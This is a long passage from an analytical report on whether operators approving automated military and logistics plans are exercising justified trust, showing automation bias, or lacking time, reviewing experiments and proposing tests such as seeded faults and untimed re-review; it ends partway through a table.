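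*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 16 people, half of them undergraduates, matched missiles on ships to planned missions. They could do this by hand or ask the software for a complete set of matches. The software's matches always met the strict requirements, such as the type of warhead, but were usually not the best available. In one scenario, participants had five minutes to finish. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to replan.

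The odds of calling on the software were about twice as high in the scenario with the late change (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance did not differ significantly. Since the software never broke a strict requirement, the experiment shows that people under pressure ask for more help, but not that they accept flawed plans more often. The best result under pressure came from a participant who trusted the software, called it after the new orders and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles, so ninety seconds was enough for that person to make one useful edit.

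Johnson, Kuchar and colleagues (2002) varied the deadline more widely in *Interaction of automation and time pressure in a route replanning task*. Participants had to move a route's waypoints when the situation on the screen changed suddenly. One study used four deadlines between 20 and 55 seconds, and a second used four between 20 and 125 seconds. Participants worked either by hand or with automation that reduced exposure to hazards, kept the route within its limits on fuel and arrival time, or did both.

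Automation helped most at the shortest deadlines and less as people had more time. People who approve an automated route because they are in a hurry may therefore be right to do so. But participants were reluctant to depart from highly automated routes even when they could still have improved them significantly. If they were just as reluctant at the longer deadlines, lack of time can't fully explain their reluctance.

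Mid-level automation produced more routing errors than full automation or no automation. Finishing a partly automated plan may therefore be harder than approving a complete plan or making one from scratch. If so, leaving more of the plan to the operator would reduce unmodified acceptance without making the result safer.

### Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected

Several experiments outside vehicle control measured more directly how pressure affects people's use of advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants judged faces with the help of a simulated recognition system and relied on it more under time pressure. The researchers expected them to accept more of the system's errors as well, but found no statistically significant increase.

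That null result is weak evidence that pressure is harmless. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell between their first and aided answers by 31.1% under low pressure, 45.3% under medium and 44.4% under high. The larger drops under medium and high pressure fit the prediction, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so participants had few chances to show a difference. Most participants failed to overturn the errors even under low pressure. More time might have helped some of them, but plainly not all.

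An experiment in pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, found that time pressure had a clearer but modest effect on reliance. A measure of how much weight participants gave to the AI's advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This measure combines right and wrong advice. More experienced participants relied on the advice less, so two operators given the same 30 seconds may treat the same plan differently. This weakens the claim that the acceptance rate reflects only the time available.

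Time pressure can also reduce mistaken rejections. Rieger and Manzey (2020) note in a paper on luggage screening that people working with a decision aid often do worse than the aid would alone. Relying on the aid more might close this gap. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an experiment by Rice and Keller in which time pressure had this effect. When people had enough time, they tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid. Under time pressure, they followed it and did as well as the aid or better. A follow-up suggested that pressure helped only when the target was hard to find.

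Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, found less benefit from extra time in a simulated medical task in which people searched for target letters. Participants searched less under time pressure, but those with a reliable aid were no worse at telling targets from non-targets than when they had more time. The aid seems to have made up for the lost searching. However, the person and the aid together always did worse than the aid alone, which suggests that people still overruled it too often.

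These results make it harder to choose between the three readings. With a reliable planner, a shorter deadline could raise the acceptance rate mainly by stopping operators from rejecting sound plans, so their approvals would be more accurate even though they were short of time. The same deadline could lead them to approve more flawed plans if the planner were poor.

### Workload and trust

Lack of time can also come from having too many jobs at once. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) asked 17 US Army aviators to manage four simultaneous tasks, including tracking a target and managing resources. When performance on a task dropped, a prompt offered to automate it. The aviators were more likely to follow the prompt when they rated their workload as higher. The average rating was about 20.8 when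 they followed it and 15.9 when they didn't.

The aviators' stated trust in automation did not predict whether they followed the prompts. They also used the automation about equally whether its reliability was 70% or 90%. If operators treat plans the same way, a high acceptance rate reflects how busy they are more than how good they think the planner is. But handing over a task differs from approving a finished plan. Each trial also lasted only about five minutes, so the aviators may not have had time to learn how reliable the automation was. Workload varied with events in each task, and the same events may have made the offer of automation more useful.

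### When pressure makes people ignore the aid

Some participants in the missile experiment did the opposite of what the time-pressure view predicts. Several said afterwards that they should have used the software when the new orders arrived, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others refused to use it at all because they didn't know how it worked and thought they could do better by hand. Boussemart and colleagues observed that the change of orders seemed to affect this second group most, because they had to rebuild their plans themselves.

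Whether people decide before or after seeing the AI's recommendation may explain some of the conflicting results. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend (2025)*, on AI support in medical emergencies, reviews an experiment in which people made their own decision before they saw the recommendation. They were more likely to switch to the recommendation when they had more time. In another experiment, people saw the recommendation at the start, and those under pressure were less likely to depart from it. In both experiments, people under pressure seem to have been more likely to keep to whichever came first, their own decision or the recommendation.

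A planner normally shows its plan before the operator has made one, so time pressure should usually raise acceptance. It could lower acceptance among operators who already have a plan in mind. In the flood example, an operator who has just decided to send aircraft 2 to the stranded vehicles may hurriedly reject a new plan. Rejections like this would lower the acceptance rate without indicating careful review.

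Spending more time on a plan doesn't guarantee a better check either. *Raising the Stakes (2025)* found that people with more at stake took longer over their decisions but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. They chose how long to take, so the longer times may reflect doubt or difficulty rather than extra checking. Still, an operator who looks at a plan for two minutes may not find out whether it is sound.

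### Whether approval is outpacing verification

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, and none from the Pentagon. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

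According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the 1,000 strikes reported for the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The commentary argues that existing review processes were not designed for that pace.

That figure assumes that one team made every decision, one after another. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each would have about 29 minutes per target. But if a single commander or lawyer also had to approve every strike, that person would still have only 86 seconds for each, even without breaks.

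Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon's public position to senators in spring 2026: "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). His statement covers whether a person approves, but not how long the person has or what they check. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

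Software can also save time without cutting checks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems before Maven combined the work. If most of the time saved came from ending such transfers, analysts could have as long as before to examine each target, though they might have less if commanders used the saved time to approve more strikes with the same staff.

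### Checks made earlier and by other people

The military's fuller reply is that the final approval is only one of several checks. Intelligence staff, weapons specialists and lawyers may all have examined a strike before it reaches the commander. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A commander who approves in ten seconds may only need to confirm that nothing has changed. In that case, the approval time would badly understate how much checking was done.

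RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary by Burak Oktenli, gives an example of checking done in advance. When US bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, planners had already chosen the targets and matched weapons to each one. The crews had little left to decide, but this was not a failure of oversight. A log of their responses to the plan might have shown 100% acceptance.

Oktenli argues that the compressed process in the 2026 campaign removed the time when someone would have checked old data, such as the entry for the school in Minab. This claim goes further than the evidence, because the entry was already years out of date and could have misled a slower review too.

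Adding reviewers also helps less than it seems to if they all consult the same record. Suppose three people each have a 50% chance of noticing a bad target. If their chances are independent, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If they all rely on the same outdated entry and fail together, they miss it 50% of the time, as often as one reviewer would alone.

Some checks by other people need time late in the process. In a coalition, a national commander can hold a "red card", the right to refuse to take part in a strike that breaks that country's rules. RUSI points out that the commander can use it only if there is time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. The War on the Rocks commentary suggests using AI to challenge proposed targets before people approve them. If such a system flagged two of the twelve assignments in a plan, an operator could check both in 16 seconds,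 but would have to rely on the system for the other ten. The commentary concedes that questioning the machine's reasoning could use up the time the software saves.

Checking in advance works better for choosing targets than for allocating aircraft. Analysts can study a building for months, but the best aircraft to attack it may depend on how fuel, weather and other strikes have changed in the last hour. In a fast campaign, someone has to check the aircraft assignments shortly before they are carried out, or approve them unchecked.

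## Whether operators accept sound plans and reject flawed ones

The three readings make different predictions about flawed plans. If operators accept plans because they have checked them and found them good, they should accept sound plans far more often than flawed ones. If they defer to the software or have no time to check, the gap should be narrower. An overall acceptance rate hides this gap because it mixes the two kinds of plan. Where q is the share of plans that are flawed,

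overall acceptance = (1 − q) × acceptance of sound plans + q × acceptance of flawed plans

Suppose that two operators, Kim and Lee, review the same 200 plans, of which 10 are flawed (q = 0.05).

| | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted | All plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 188 of 190 (98.9%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Lee | 181 of 190 (95.3%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |

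The formula gives about 0.95 for both Kim (0.95 × 0.989 + 0.05 × 0.2) and Lee (0.95 × 0.953 + 0.05 × 0.9), yet Kim stops eight flawed plans and Lee stops one. Lee's review barely reduces the share of flawed plans, from 5% before the review to about 4.7% of the plans Lee approves.

With these 200 plans, an operator who accepts 95% could have accepted anywhere from zero to ten flawed ones. The overall rate establishes that an operator accepted flawed plans only when it exceeds the share of sound plans. An operator who accepts 98% has approved 196 plans, and since only 190 are sound, at least six of the approved plans must be flawed. But this inference requires knowing how many plans are flawed, which a log of approvals doesn't record.

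Ten flawed plans are also a small sample. Kim accepted two of the ten, which is consistent with a long-run acceptance rate for flawed plans between about 3% and 56%. If 2% of plans are flawed, an organisation needs about 5,000 plans to collect 100 flawed ones, unless it inserts faults on purpose.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. In this model, each plan gives the operator an impression of its quality. Sound plans look better on average, but some flawed plans look better than some sound ones. The operator accepts every plan that looks better than some cut-off.

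*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that sound and flawed plans make, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the operator can't tell them apart. *Response bias*, written c, is the position of the cut-off. A negative value means that the operator leans towards accepting. Both can be calculated from the conditional acceptance rates:

d′ = z(sound plans accepted) − z(flawed plans accepted)

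c = −½ × [z(sound plans accepted) + z(flawed plans accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Kim's sensitivity is about 3.1 and Lee's is about 0.4. Their bias scores are about −0.7 and −1.5, so both lean towards accepting, Lee more strongly.

Response bias describes a pattern of answers, whatever the cause, so it is not the same as automation bias, and a strong lean towards accepting can be sensible. For example, an operator with a sensitivity of 2 might review the same 200 plans. If accepting a flawed plan does as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the operator makes the fewest mistakes with a bias of about −1.5, accepting 99% of the sound plans and 68% of the flawed ones, or 98% overall. If accepting a flawed plan does 19 times as much harm, the best bias at the same sensitivity is zero, and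 the operator accepts 84% of the sound plans and 16% of the flawed ones, or 81% overall.

### Choosing Plan A or Plan B

The most detailed figures come from a series of experiments at the University of Western Australia, including the two-vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues. Participants in the series compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, which have stated weights, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. They then choose the vehicle the software recommends (Plan A) or the alternative (Plan B). The software makes a mistake when it misses or miscalculates the effect of a condition on the route, such as rain.

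*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. In the first, 73 students each completed 150 missions, and the software was right 80% of the time. The low-transparency display showed only how the software weighed the three qualities. The high-transparency display also showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores. In a third condition, participants chose between the two displays on each mission.

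In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students each completed 200 missions with software that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw the software's confidence in each recommendation. The table gives the results of both experiments. The last column applies the formula to the two conditional rates.

| Experiment and display | Advice that was right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted |
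|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, low transparency | 80% | 88% | about 28% | 76% |
| 2025, high transparency | 80% | 92% | about 33% | 80% |
| 2025, participant's choice | 80% | 91% | about 31% | 79% |
| 2024, low transparency | 75% | 85% | 28% | 71% |
| 2024, high transparency | 75% | 91% | 27% | 75% |
| 2024, low transparency with confidence | 75% | 87% | 28% | 72% |
| 2024, high transparency with confidence | 75% | 91% | 27% | 75% |

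The 2025 figures for wrong advice are estimates calculated from the average acceptance of right advice and the average bias score. The same method reproduces the 2024 figures to within three percentage points. In 2024, missions not answered within 25 seconds counted as mistakes, so the true acceptance of wrong advice may be slightly lower than the table shows.

Participants accepted correct advice about three times as often as wrong advice. But they still accepted between a quarter and a third of the wrong advice, even though the screen showed everything they needed to reject it.

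With high transparency, participants accepted 80% of the recommendations in the 2025 experiment and 75% in the 2024 experiment, exactly the rates a perfect reviewer would have had. The rates matched because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancelled out. In every 100 missions of the 2024 experiment, participants rejected about seven right recommendations and accepted about seven wrong ones. An acceptance rate equal to the planner's known accuracy therefore does not show that the operator is approving the right plans.

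High transparency mainly helped participants accept right advice, as it had in the time-pressure experiment by Tatasciore and Loft. It had no statistically significant effect on how often they rejected wrong advice in either study. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled six experiments from the series. High transparency increased participants' sensitivity and made them more inclined to agree, but it did not reliably improve their rejection of wrong advice. Better displays could therefore raise the acceptance rate by helping operators accept sound plans, without making them better at stopping flawed ones.

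Letting people choose when to see the fuller display didn't make their decisions more accurate than a fixed display did, either. In the first 2025 experiment, participants chose it on 39% of missions, mostly those they had rated as harder, and 12 of the 73 never chose it. In the second, 88 students chose it on 43% of missions, and 21 of them never did.

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether the recommendations were useful. Each of their 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations, 82.5% of which were right, and 60 without. The students chose the correct vehicle 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been correct 82.5% of the time. To reach 89%, the students must have rejected at least 37% of the wrong recommendations on average, even if they accepted every right one.

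Recommendations made participants slightly worse at checking the software's calculations. Those who saw the calculations had to say whether they were accurate, and they answered correctly 93% of the time with recommendations and 94% without. The difference was statistically significant, and it fits the claim that people look less closely when given a proposal. But it was tiny, and participants still made better choices with the recommendations than without them.

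### When the advice is usually right

Operators might catch a smaller share of a planner's mistakes when the planner is more reliable. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested this with 193 participants, who each completed 120 missions. The software was 65% reliable for half of them and 90% reliable for the other half. Participants with the high-transparency display accepted 24% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable software and 35% from the more reliable software.

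The evidence for this difference is moderate. Reliability had no significant effect on the acceptance of wrong advice with the medium-transparency display, or across both displays combined. Each participant in the 90% group saw at most 12 wrong recommendations. Any mission with a miscalculation also counted as unreliable, even when the recommended vehicle was correct, so q was lower than 35% and 10%.

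The software's reliability also affected how participants treated correct advice. Gegoff and colleagues counted a "hit" only if the participant correctly chose Plan A and correctly judged whether the software's information was accurate. Hits were less common with the less reliable software at medium transparency, but not at high transparency. The high-transparency display seems to have kept participants from dismissing the less reliable software's good advice, but not from trusting the more reliable software's bad advice.

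The confidence messages in the 2024 experiment give a cleaner comparison because the same people saw both kinds. The software labelled half of its recommendations "somewhat confident", and 60% of these were right. It labelled the other half "highly confident", and 90% of these were right. Participants knew these percentages.

| Display | Software's confidence | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
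|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | Somewhat (60% right) | 85% | 26% |
| Low transparency | Highly (90% right) | 89% | 38% |
| High transparency | Somewhat (60% right) | 89% | 25% |
| High transparency | Highly (90% right) | 93% | 33% |

Participants accepted more advice, both right and wrong, when the software labelled it "highly confident". Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity) did not change significantly, but they lowered their threshold for accepting it (their bias score moved from −0.23 to −0.53). Each display had only five wrong "highly confident" recommendations, so each person's rate is a rough estimate, but the average shift across 67 people was clear (p < 0.001).

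Lowering the cut-off was reasonable, and participants who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible should have lowered it further. When the software was highly confident, they chose the wrong vehicle on about 14% of missions with low transparency and 10% with high transparency. They would have been wrong on 10% if they had accepted all of this advice unread. Checking was much more useful when the software was only somewhat confident. Participants were then wrong on 17% to 19% of missions, compared with 40% if they had accepted everything.

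Checking brought no overall gain when the advice was highly confident, which is a fair argument for high acceptance. Participants still stopped about two-thirds of the wrong recommendations in that group, but they also rejected good ones. Stopping the errors wasn't worth losing that good advice if the wrong vehicle means a few minutes' delay, but it probably was if the wrong vehicle means an attack on the wrong building.

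Applying any of these rates to a planner that is wrong 2% of the time would be risky, because none of the experiments tested advice that was wrong so seldom. If operators accepted 27% of the planner's flawed plans, about 5 of the 20 flawed plans in every 1,000 would get through. The experiments suggest that operators would accept a larger share as flaws became rarer.

### The IMPACT experiments

The US military's IMPACT project studied a similar choice in the defence of a coastal base. An operator directs air, ground and naval vehicles to respond to suspicious activity, and the software proposes which vehicles to send and by what route. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, 2016), the software offered a preferred plan and a second choice for every mission.

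*Humans and Autonomy*, an Army Research Laboratory report by Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), summarises the results. Each participant worked through 24 scenarios, eight at each of three levels of transparency. The basic display showed only the plans. The middle level added the software's reasoning, and the highest also added predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. Plan A was the better choice in 63% of scenarios. Misuse and disuse were both lower at the two higher levels.

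In a follow-up, Stowers and colleagues separated the uncertainty information from the predictions. Participants did better when they could see how uncertain the software was, most clearly in rejecting wrong advice.

This conflicts with the Australian results, in which transparency hardly changed the rejection of wrong advice. One possible reason is that the IMPACT software was wrong 37% of the time, which gave people more cause to look for mistakes. The displays also differed, and none of the Australian ones in the table showed which of the software's inputs were uncertain. Some of the difference may be due to chance. At each level of transparency in Mercado's experiment, a participant saw only about three wrong recommendations, so one extra mistake raised that person's misuse rate by 33 percentage points.

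### From two vehicles to a full plan

Most participants in these experiments were not operators. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022) that 12 of 17 transparency experiments used students or other non-experts, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The Australian students were still improving during the sessions. They also learned after every mission whether the software had been right, which few operators of a real planner would. Experienced staff might spot more flaws, or they might be used to approving plans whose results they never see.

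Having only two options makes rejection unusually easy. When Plan A was wrong, Plan B was right, so anyone who rejected the bad plan got the good one. Guessing at random would have stopped half of the wrong recommendations. An operator who rejects a flawed flood plan still has to find a better one among billions. If the operator notices the fault in eight of ten flawed plans but repairs only four of them properly, six flawed plans will still reach the aircraft, although the log will contain only two unmodified acceptances. The full IMPACT system is closer to the flood case because its operator can change any part of a plan at any time, as *Human–Autonomy Teaming* explains.

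Accepting and rejecting also took the same effort in the experiments, one click each. Under management by exception, where the software's decision stands unless the operator vetoes it, accepting takes no effort. *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared several levels of autonomy in a task with planted errors, including two wrongly labelled targets per condition. Participants knew that the software would make mistakes about one time in ten. As autonomy increased, more of them left the wrong labels uncorrected, and the share was highest under management by exception. The results for choosing a route were more favourable to automation. Participants picked the wrong route four times when working manually, never when the software only gave advice, once when it needed their consent, and twice under management by exception. These numbers are too small to rank the levels of autonomy.

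No mistake in the Australian experiments could hurt anyone. In the first 2025 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues labelled some missions high-risk, meaning a wrong choice would cost the participant more of a bonus worth up to 30 Australian dollars. The label had no significant effect on how often people accepted right or wrong advice. In an earlier experiment in the series that used the same method, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when the risk was high. We can infer little from either result about how an officer would treat a plan that could kill someone.

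### When there is no agreed right answer

The experiments also had the advantage of a right answer decided in advance, which real operations often lack. Suppose that one vehicle needs 10 minutes to arrive and has a discovery score of 40, while another needs 20 minutes and has a score of 20, and lower is better for both. If travel time has a weight of 80%, the totals are 16 and 20, so the faster vehicle is the better choice, but if the two qualities count equally, the totals are 25 and 20, and the slower vehicle is better. Two competent commanders who disagree about the weights could therefore each call the other's plan flawed.

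Some plans are flawed under any sensible weighting of objectives, such as those that send an aircraft without enough fuel to return or assign a target on the no-strike list. When people could reasonably disagree about whether a plan is flawed, conditional acceptance rates arguably measure only whether the operator agrees with whoever marked the plans. An organisation could calculate one acceptance rate for plans with clear faults and treat disputed plans separately.

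Disputed plans can go to a panel of experienced planners who don't know what the operator decided, with a plan counted as flawed if most of them would change it. The panel has to be very accurate because flawed plans are rare. If a panel correctly identifies all ten flawed plans in the earlier example but also labels 5% of the 190 sound ones as flawed, it adds 9.5 sound plans to the "flawed" group on average, so nearly half of that group is actually sound. Kim, who accepted 20% of the truly flawed plans, would then appear to have accepted about 58%.

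Adding reviewers makes it less likely that a sound plan will be called flawed, though it helps less if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each of five reviewers wrongly calls 10% of sound plans flawed, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority will be wrong about fewer than 1% of sound plans. When the panel splits three to two, it seems better to report the plan as disputed than to count it as flawed.

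Another approach is to measure *regret*, the difference in value between the best available plan and the plan the operator accepted. Software can estimate it afterwards by searching for longer, using only the information available at the time. If the accepted flood plan scores 92 and the longer search finds one scoring 97, the regret is 5 points. Regret doesn't require a sharp line between sound and flawed plans. If an operator accepts 98% of plans with a regret below 2 points but only 30% of those above 10, acceptance follows plan quality.

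Regret is only as good as the formula that produces the scores. If the formula ignores schools, the most efficient plan would have zero regret even if it attacked a school. Regret also cannot determine what the weights should be, but analysts can calculate it under several sets of weights that commanders have agreed on in advance. A plan that does badly under all of them is a fair test of the operator. If a plan does badly under only one set, as in the choice between the two vehicles above, the operator's decision mostly shows which weights they agree with.

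## Tests that separate bias from lack of time

When an operator approves a flawed plan, the log entry is the same whether the operator deferred to the software or ran out of time. The two explanations differ in whether the same operator would have caught the fault with more time.

Five observations bear on this. The table gives what each reading predicts.

| Observation | Justified trust | Automation bias | Lack of time |
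|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of seeded faults | Low if the operator checks each plan, high if the operator relies on the planner's record | High | High at a fast tempo, low at a slow one |
| Change when the deadline is removed | Little | Little, so the operator still accepts flawed plans | Acceptance of flawed plans falls sharply |
| Change when the operator plans first, with the same total time | Little | Acceptance of flawed plans falls | Little, or acceptance rises because less time is left for review |
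| Time spent before approving | Longer when something looks wrong | Short, with time left over | Close to the deadline |
| Information opened before approving | The items that matter most | Few items, or many that the operator doesn't take in | As many as the time allows |

Justified trust is the hardest of the three explanations to identify from behaviour. An operator who skips the check because reviewers found no faults in thousands of similar plans will accept seeded faults, approve quickly and open little of the supporting information, much as a biased operator would. The two differ in whether that evidence exists and whether the operator knows about it. These tests are therefore better at distinguishing lack of time from bias or justified trust than at distinguishing bias from justified trust.

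### Seeded faults and airport X-rays

Airports already seed faults in routine work. Real bombs and guns rarely turn up in passengers' bags, so many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. The system records the share of these threats that each security officer finds. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report a usual detection rate of about 80% to 90%, and found a rate of 88% at the airport they studied. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

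A planning tool could work in a similar way:

1. Experienced planners collect flawed plans, preferably from past operations, and agree that each has a clear fault.
2. The software mixes these plans with ordinary ones, without warning the operator.
3. It records whether the operator accepts, changes or rejects each one.
4. If the operator approves a seeded plan, the software cancels it before it reaches a vehicle and offers a sound plan instead.

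If an operator sees 29 seeded flawed plans and accepts none, we can be 95% confident that the operator accepts fewer than 10% of flawed plans in the long run. An operator who accepts 10% has a 0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row, but a 0.9²⁸ ≈ 5.2% chance of catching 28, so 28 plans are too few for 95% confidence. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), a NASA document on inspecting spacecraft parts for cracks, also gives 29 flawed specimens as the minimum for one standard way of showing 90% detection at 95% confidence.

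If 5% of plans are flawed, an operator has to review about 580 plans to see 29 flawed ones (29 / 0.05). If 2% are flawed, the number rises to 1,450. Even an operator who accepts only 5% of flawed plans in the long run has just a 23% chance of catching all 29, so missing one isn't proof of poor checking. If the operator misses one, the test needs 46 flawed plans in total to support the same conclusion.

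The operator's decisions on sound plans matter too, because an operator who rejected every plan would catch all 29 faults. Koshti and colleagues make the same point about inspectors who call every part cracked. Of the 580 plans, 551 are sound. If the operator rejects at most one of these, we can be 95% confident that the operator's long-run rate of rejecting sound plans is below 1%.

Seeded faults have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport security officers to rate 600 of the doctored images, and after weighting, 34% contained either a visible sign of editing or an unlikely scenario. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie in plain view on top of a small purse. Officers who notice these flaws could start looking for signs of editing instead of weapons. In the flood example,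 a fault made by swapping two aircraft at random might leave two long routes crossing on the map, which operators would soon learn to spot.

Seeding also makes faults more common, and people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. A test that raises the share of flawed plans from 1% to 5% may therefore make operators more watchful than they are in ordinary work. With weapons, it would be safer to seed faults only in exercises or replays, since a failure at the fourth step could kill someone.

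A low catch rate at a single tempo doesn't show why the operator missed the faults, because automation bias and lack of time would both lower the catch rate. Telling them apart requires changing the deadline.

### A second look without a deadline

In an untimed review, an operator re-examines plans they accepted under a deadline. Suppose an operator accepted 40 flawed plans during a month of work. Some weeks later, the operator sees them again, mixed with sound plans, with the same information on the screen but no time limit. If the operator now rejects most of the flawed plans and accepts most of the sound ones, lack of time is a good explanation for the original mistakes.

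But some answers would change even without extra time. An operator who has a 60% chance of accepting any given flawed plan, however long the review, would reject 40% of them on a second look. The operator should therefore review half of the 40 plans again under the original deadline and the other half without a deadline. If the operator rejects 8 of the 20 plans with the deadline and 15 of the 20 without it, the extra time accounts for about seven of those 15 rejections.

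In a review room, unlike a control room, the operator also has no other vehicles to watch and probably knows that someone is checking the answers. Some operators will remember a plan and defend their first decision. If the operator accepts a flawed plan again, the reason may be bias, or the screen may not show the fault. A new reviewer who has the same information but doesn't know what the software recommended can help distinguish the two. If that person can't find the fault either, the display is a likelier explanation than bias.

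### Planning before seeing the machine's plan

Unlike removing the deadline, a plan-first comparison changes when operators see the software's plan. In one condition, operators have 60 seconds to plan, then see the software's plan and have another 60 seconds to choose. In the other, they can see the software's plan for all 120 seconds. The total time has to be the same, or a difference in acceptance could come from the deadline rather than the order. If operators accept fewer flawed plans when they plan first, seeing the software's plan from the start probably made them more likely to accept flawed ones.

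The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* used a similar order, with a two-week gap. Its 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images without help, then repeated the task with AI advice. In about 7% of cases, an expert changed a right answer to a wrong one after the AI gave wrong advice. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), reports 38 such changes, compared with 29 in which the AI led an expert to correct a mistake.

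These 38 cases are stronger evidence of bias than simple acceptance of wrong advice, because the experts had already answered correctly. But people's estimates of the same image vary from week to week, and the experts did only one round without AI, so we can't tell how many of the 38 estimates would have changed without advice.

Separate unaided trials avoid the long gap. In *Automated decision aids*, an experiment on detecting conflicts between aircraft, participants made more errors with wrong advice than with no advice. The flight-planning experiment, which included pilots who sketched their own routes, made the same kind of comparison between groups.

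The plan-first test is hard to use with large plans. Few people could assign twelve tasks to six aircraft in a minute, and their plan would almost never match the software's. Operators could instead assign only the three tasks farthest from base, where a mistake would waste the most fuel. People also become attached to their own first answer, especially in a hurry. If planning first lowers acceptance of sound plans as much as flawed ones, operators are defending their own plans rather than finding more faults.

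### How long the operator takes

A simpler measure is the share of the available time that the operator uses. An operator who approves a plan after 28 of 30 seconds may well have wanted more time, while one who approves it after 8 of 120 seconds and then waits for the next plan probably did not.

In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants had 60 seconds to choose a vehicle. Their correct decisions took an average of 16.1 seconds with a recommendation and 17.4 seconds without one, so they typically left more than 40 seconds unused. Lack of time therefore seems a poor explanation for most of their mistakes. But the averages cover only correct decisions, and the wrong ones may have taken more or less time.

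A more telling test is whether an operator slows down when a plan is flawed. In *Automated decision aids*, participants who correctly overruled wrong advice took longer than they did on matching decisions without advice. If disagreeing with a plan takes longer than agreeing with it, a tight deadline will prevent more rejections than approvals. That supports the lack-of-time explanation, but it also means that an operator who approves everything at the same quick pace, with time to spare, is probably not checking much.

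An operator with 120 seconds to review a plan may approve it in 20 because another aircraft is low on fuel, so unused time on one plan isn't always spare time. A fair measure of spare time would count only the seconds in which the operator had nothing else to do. It would also allow for experience, since an expert may see in five seconds what takes a beginner 50.

### Opening the right information and missing what it shows

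A log of which items the operator opened before approving seems to come closer to recording the check itself. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid gave 42 of them a diagnosis, while the other 14 had to work it out themselves. Each instrument reading stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the click log recorded which readings each person had opened.

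The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got the next one wrong. Although the researchers had told everyone to check, 18 of the 42 participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Eleven of those 18 had opened all the readings they needed, and the other seven had not.

Only one of the 14 unaided participants got the same fault wrong. They had the same side tasks and more work on each fault, so there seems to have been enough time to find the right answer. If the aid had made no difference, aided participants would do worse by at least this much only about 1% of the time. This comparison is better evidence for bias than anything in the click log.

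In the log, participants who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent about the same as before. The first group may have slowed down because they noticed the contradiction, in which case a longer deadline would not have helped people who hadn't noticed it.

The same researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out what people had taken in. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. In *Misuse of automation*, the first report of this experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the answers to sort the 11 people who had accepted the diagnosis.

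| Cause of the mistake | Readings opened | What the person recalled | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | Only some of those needed | Not needed to classify the mistake | 6 |
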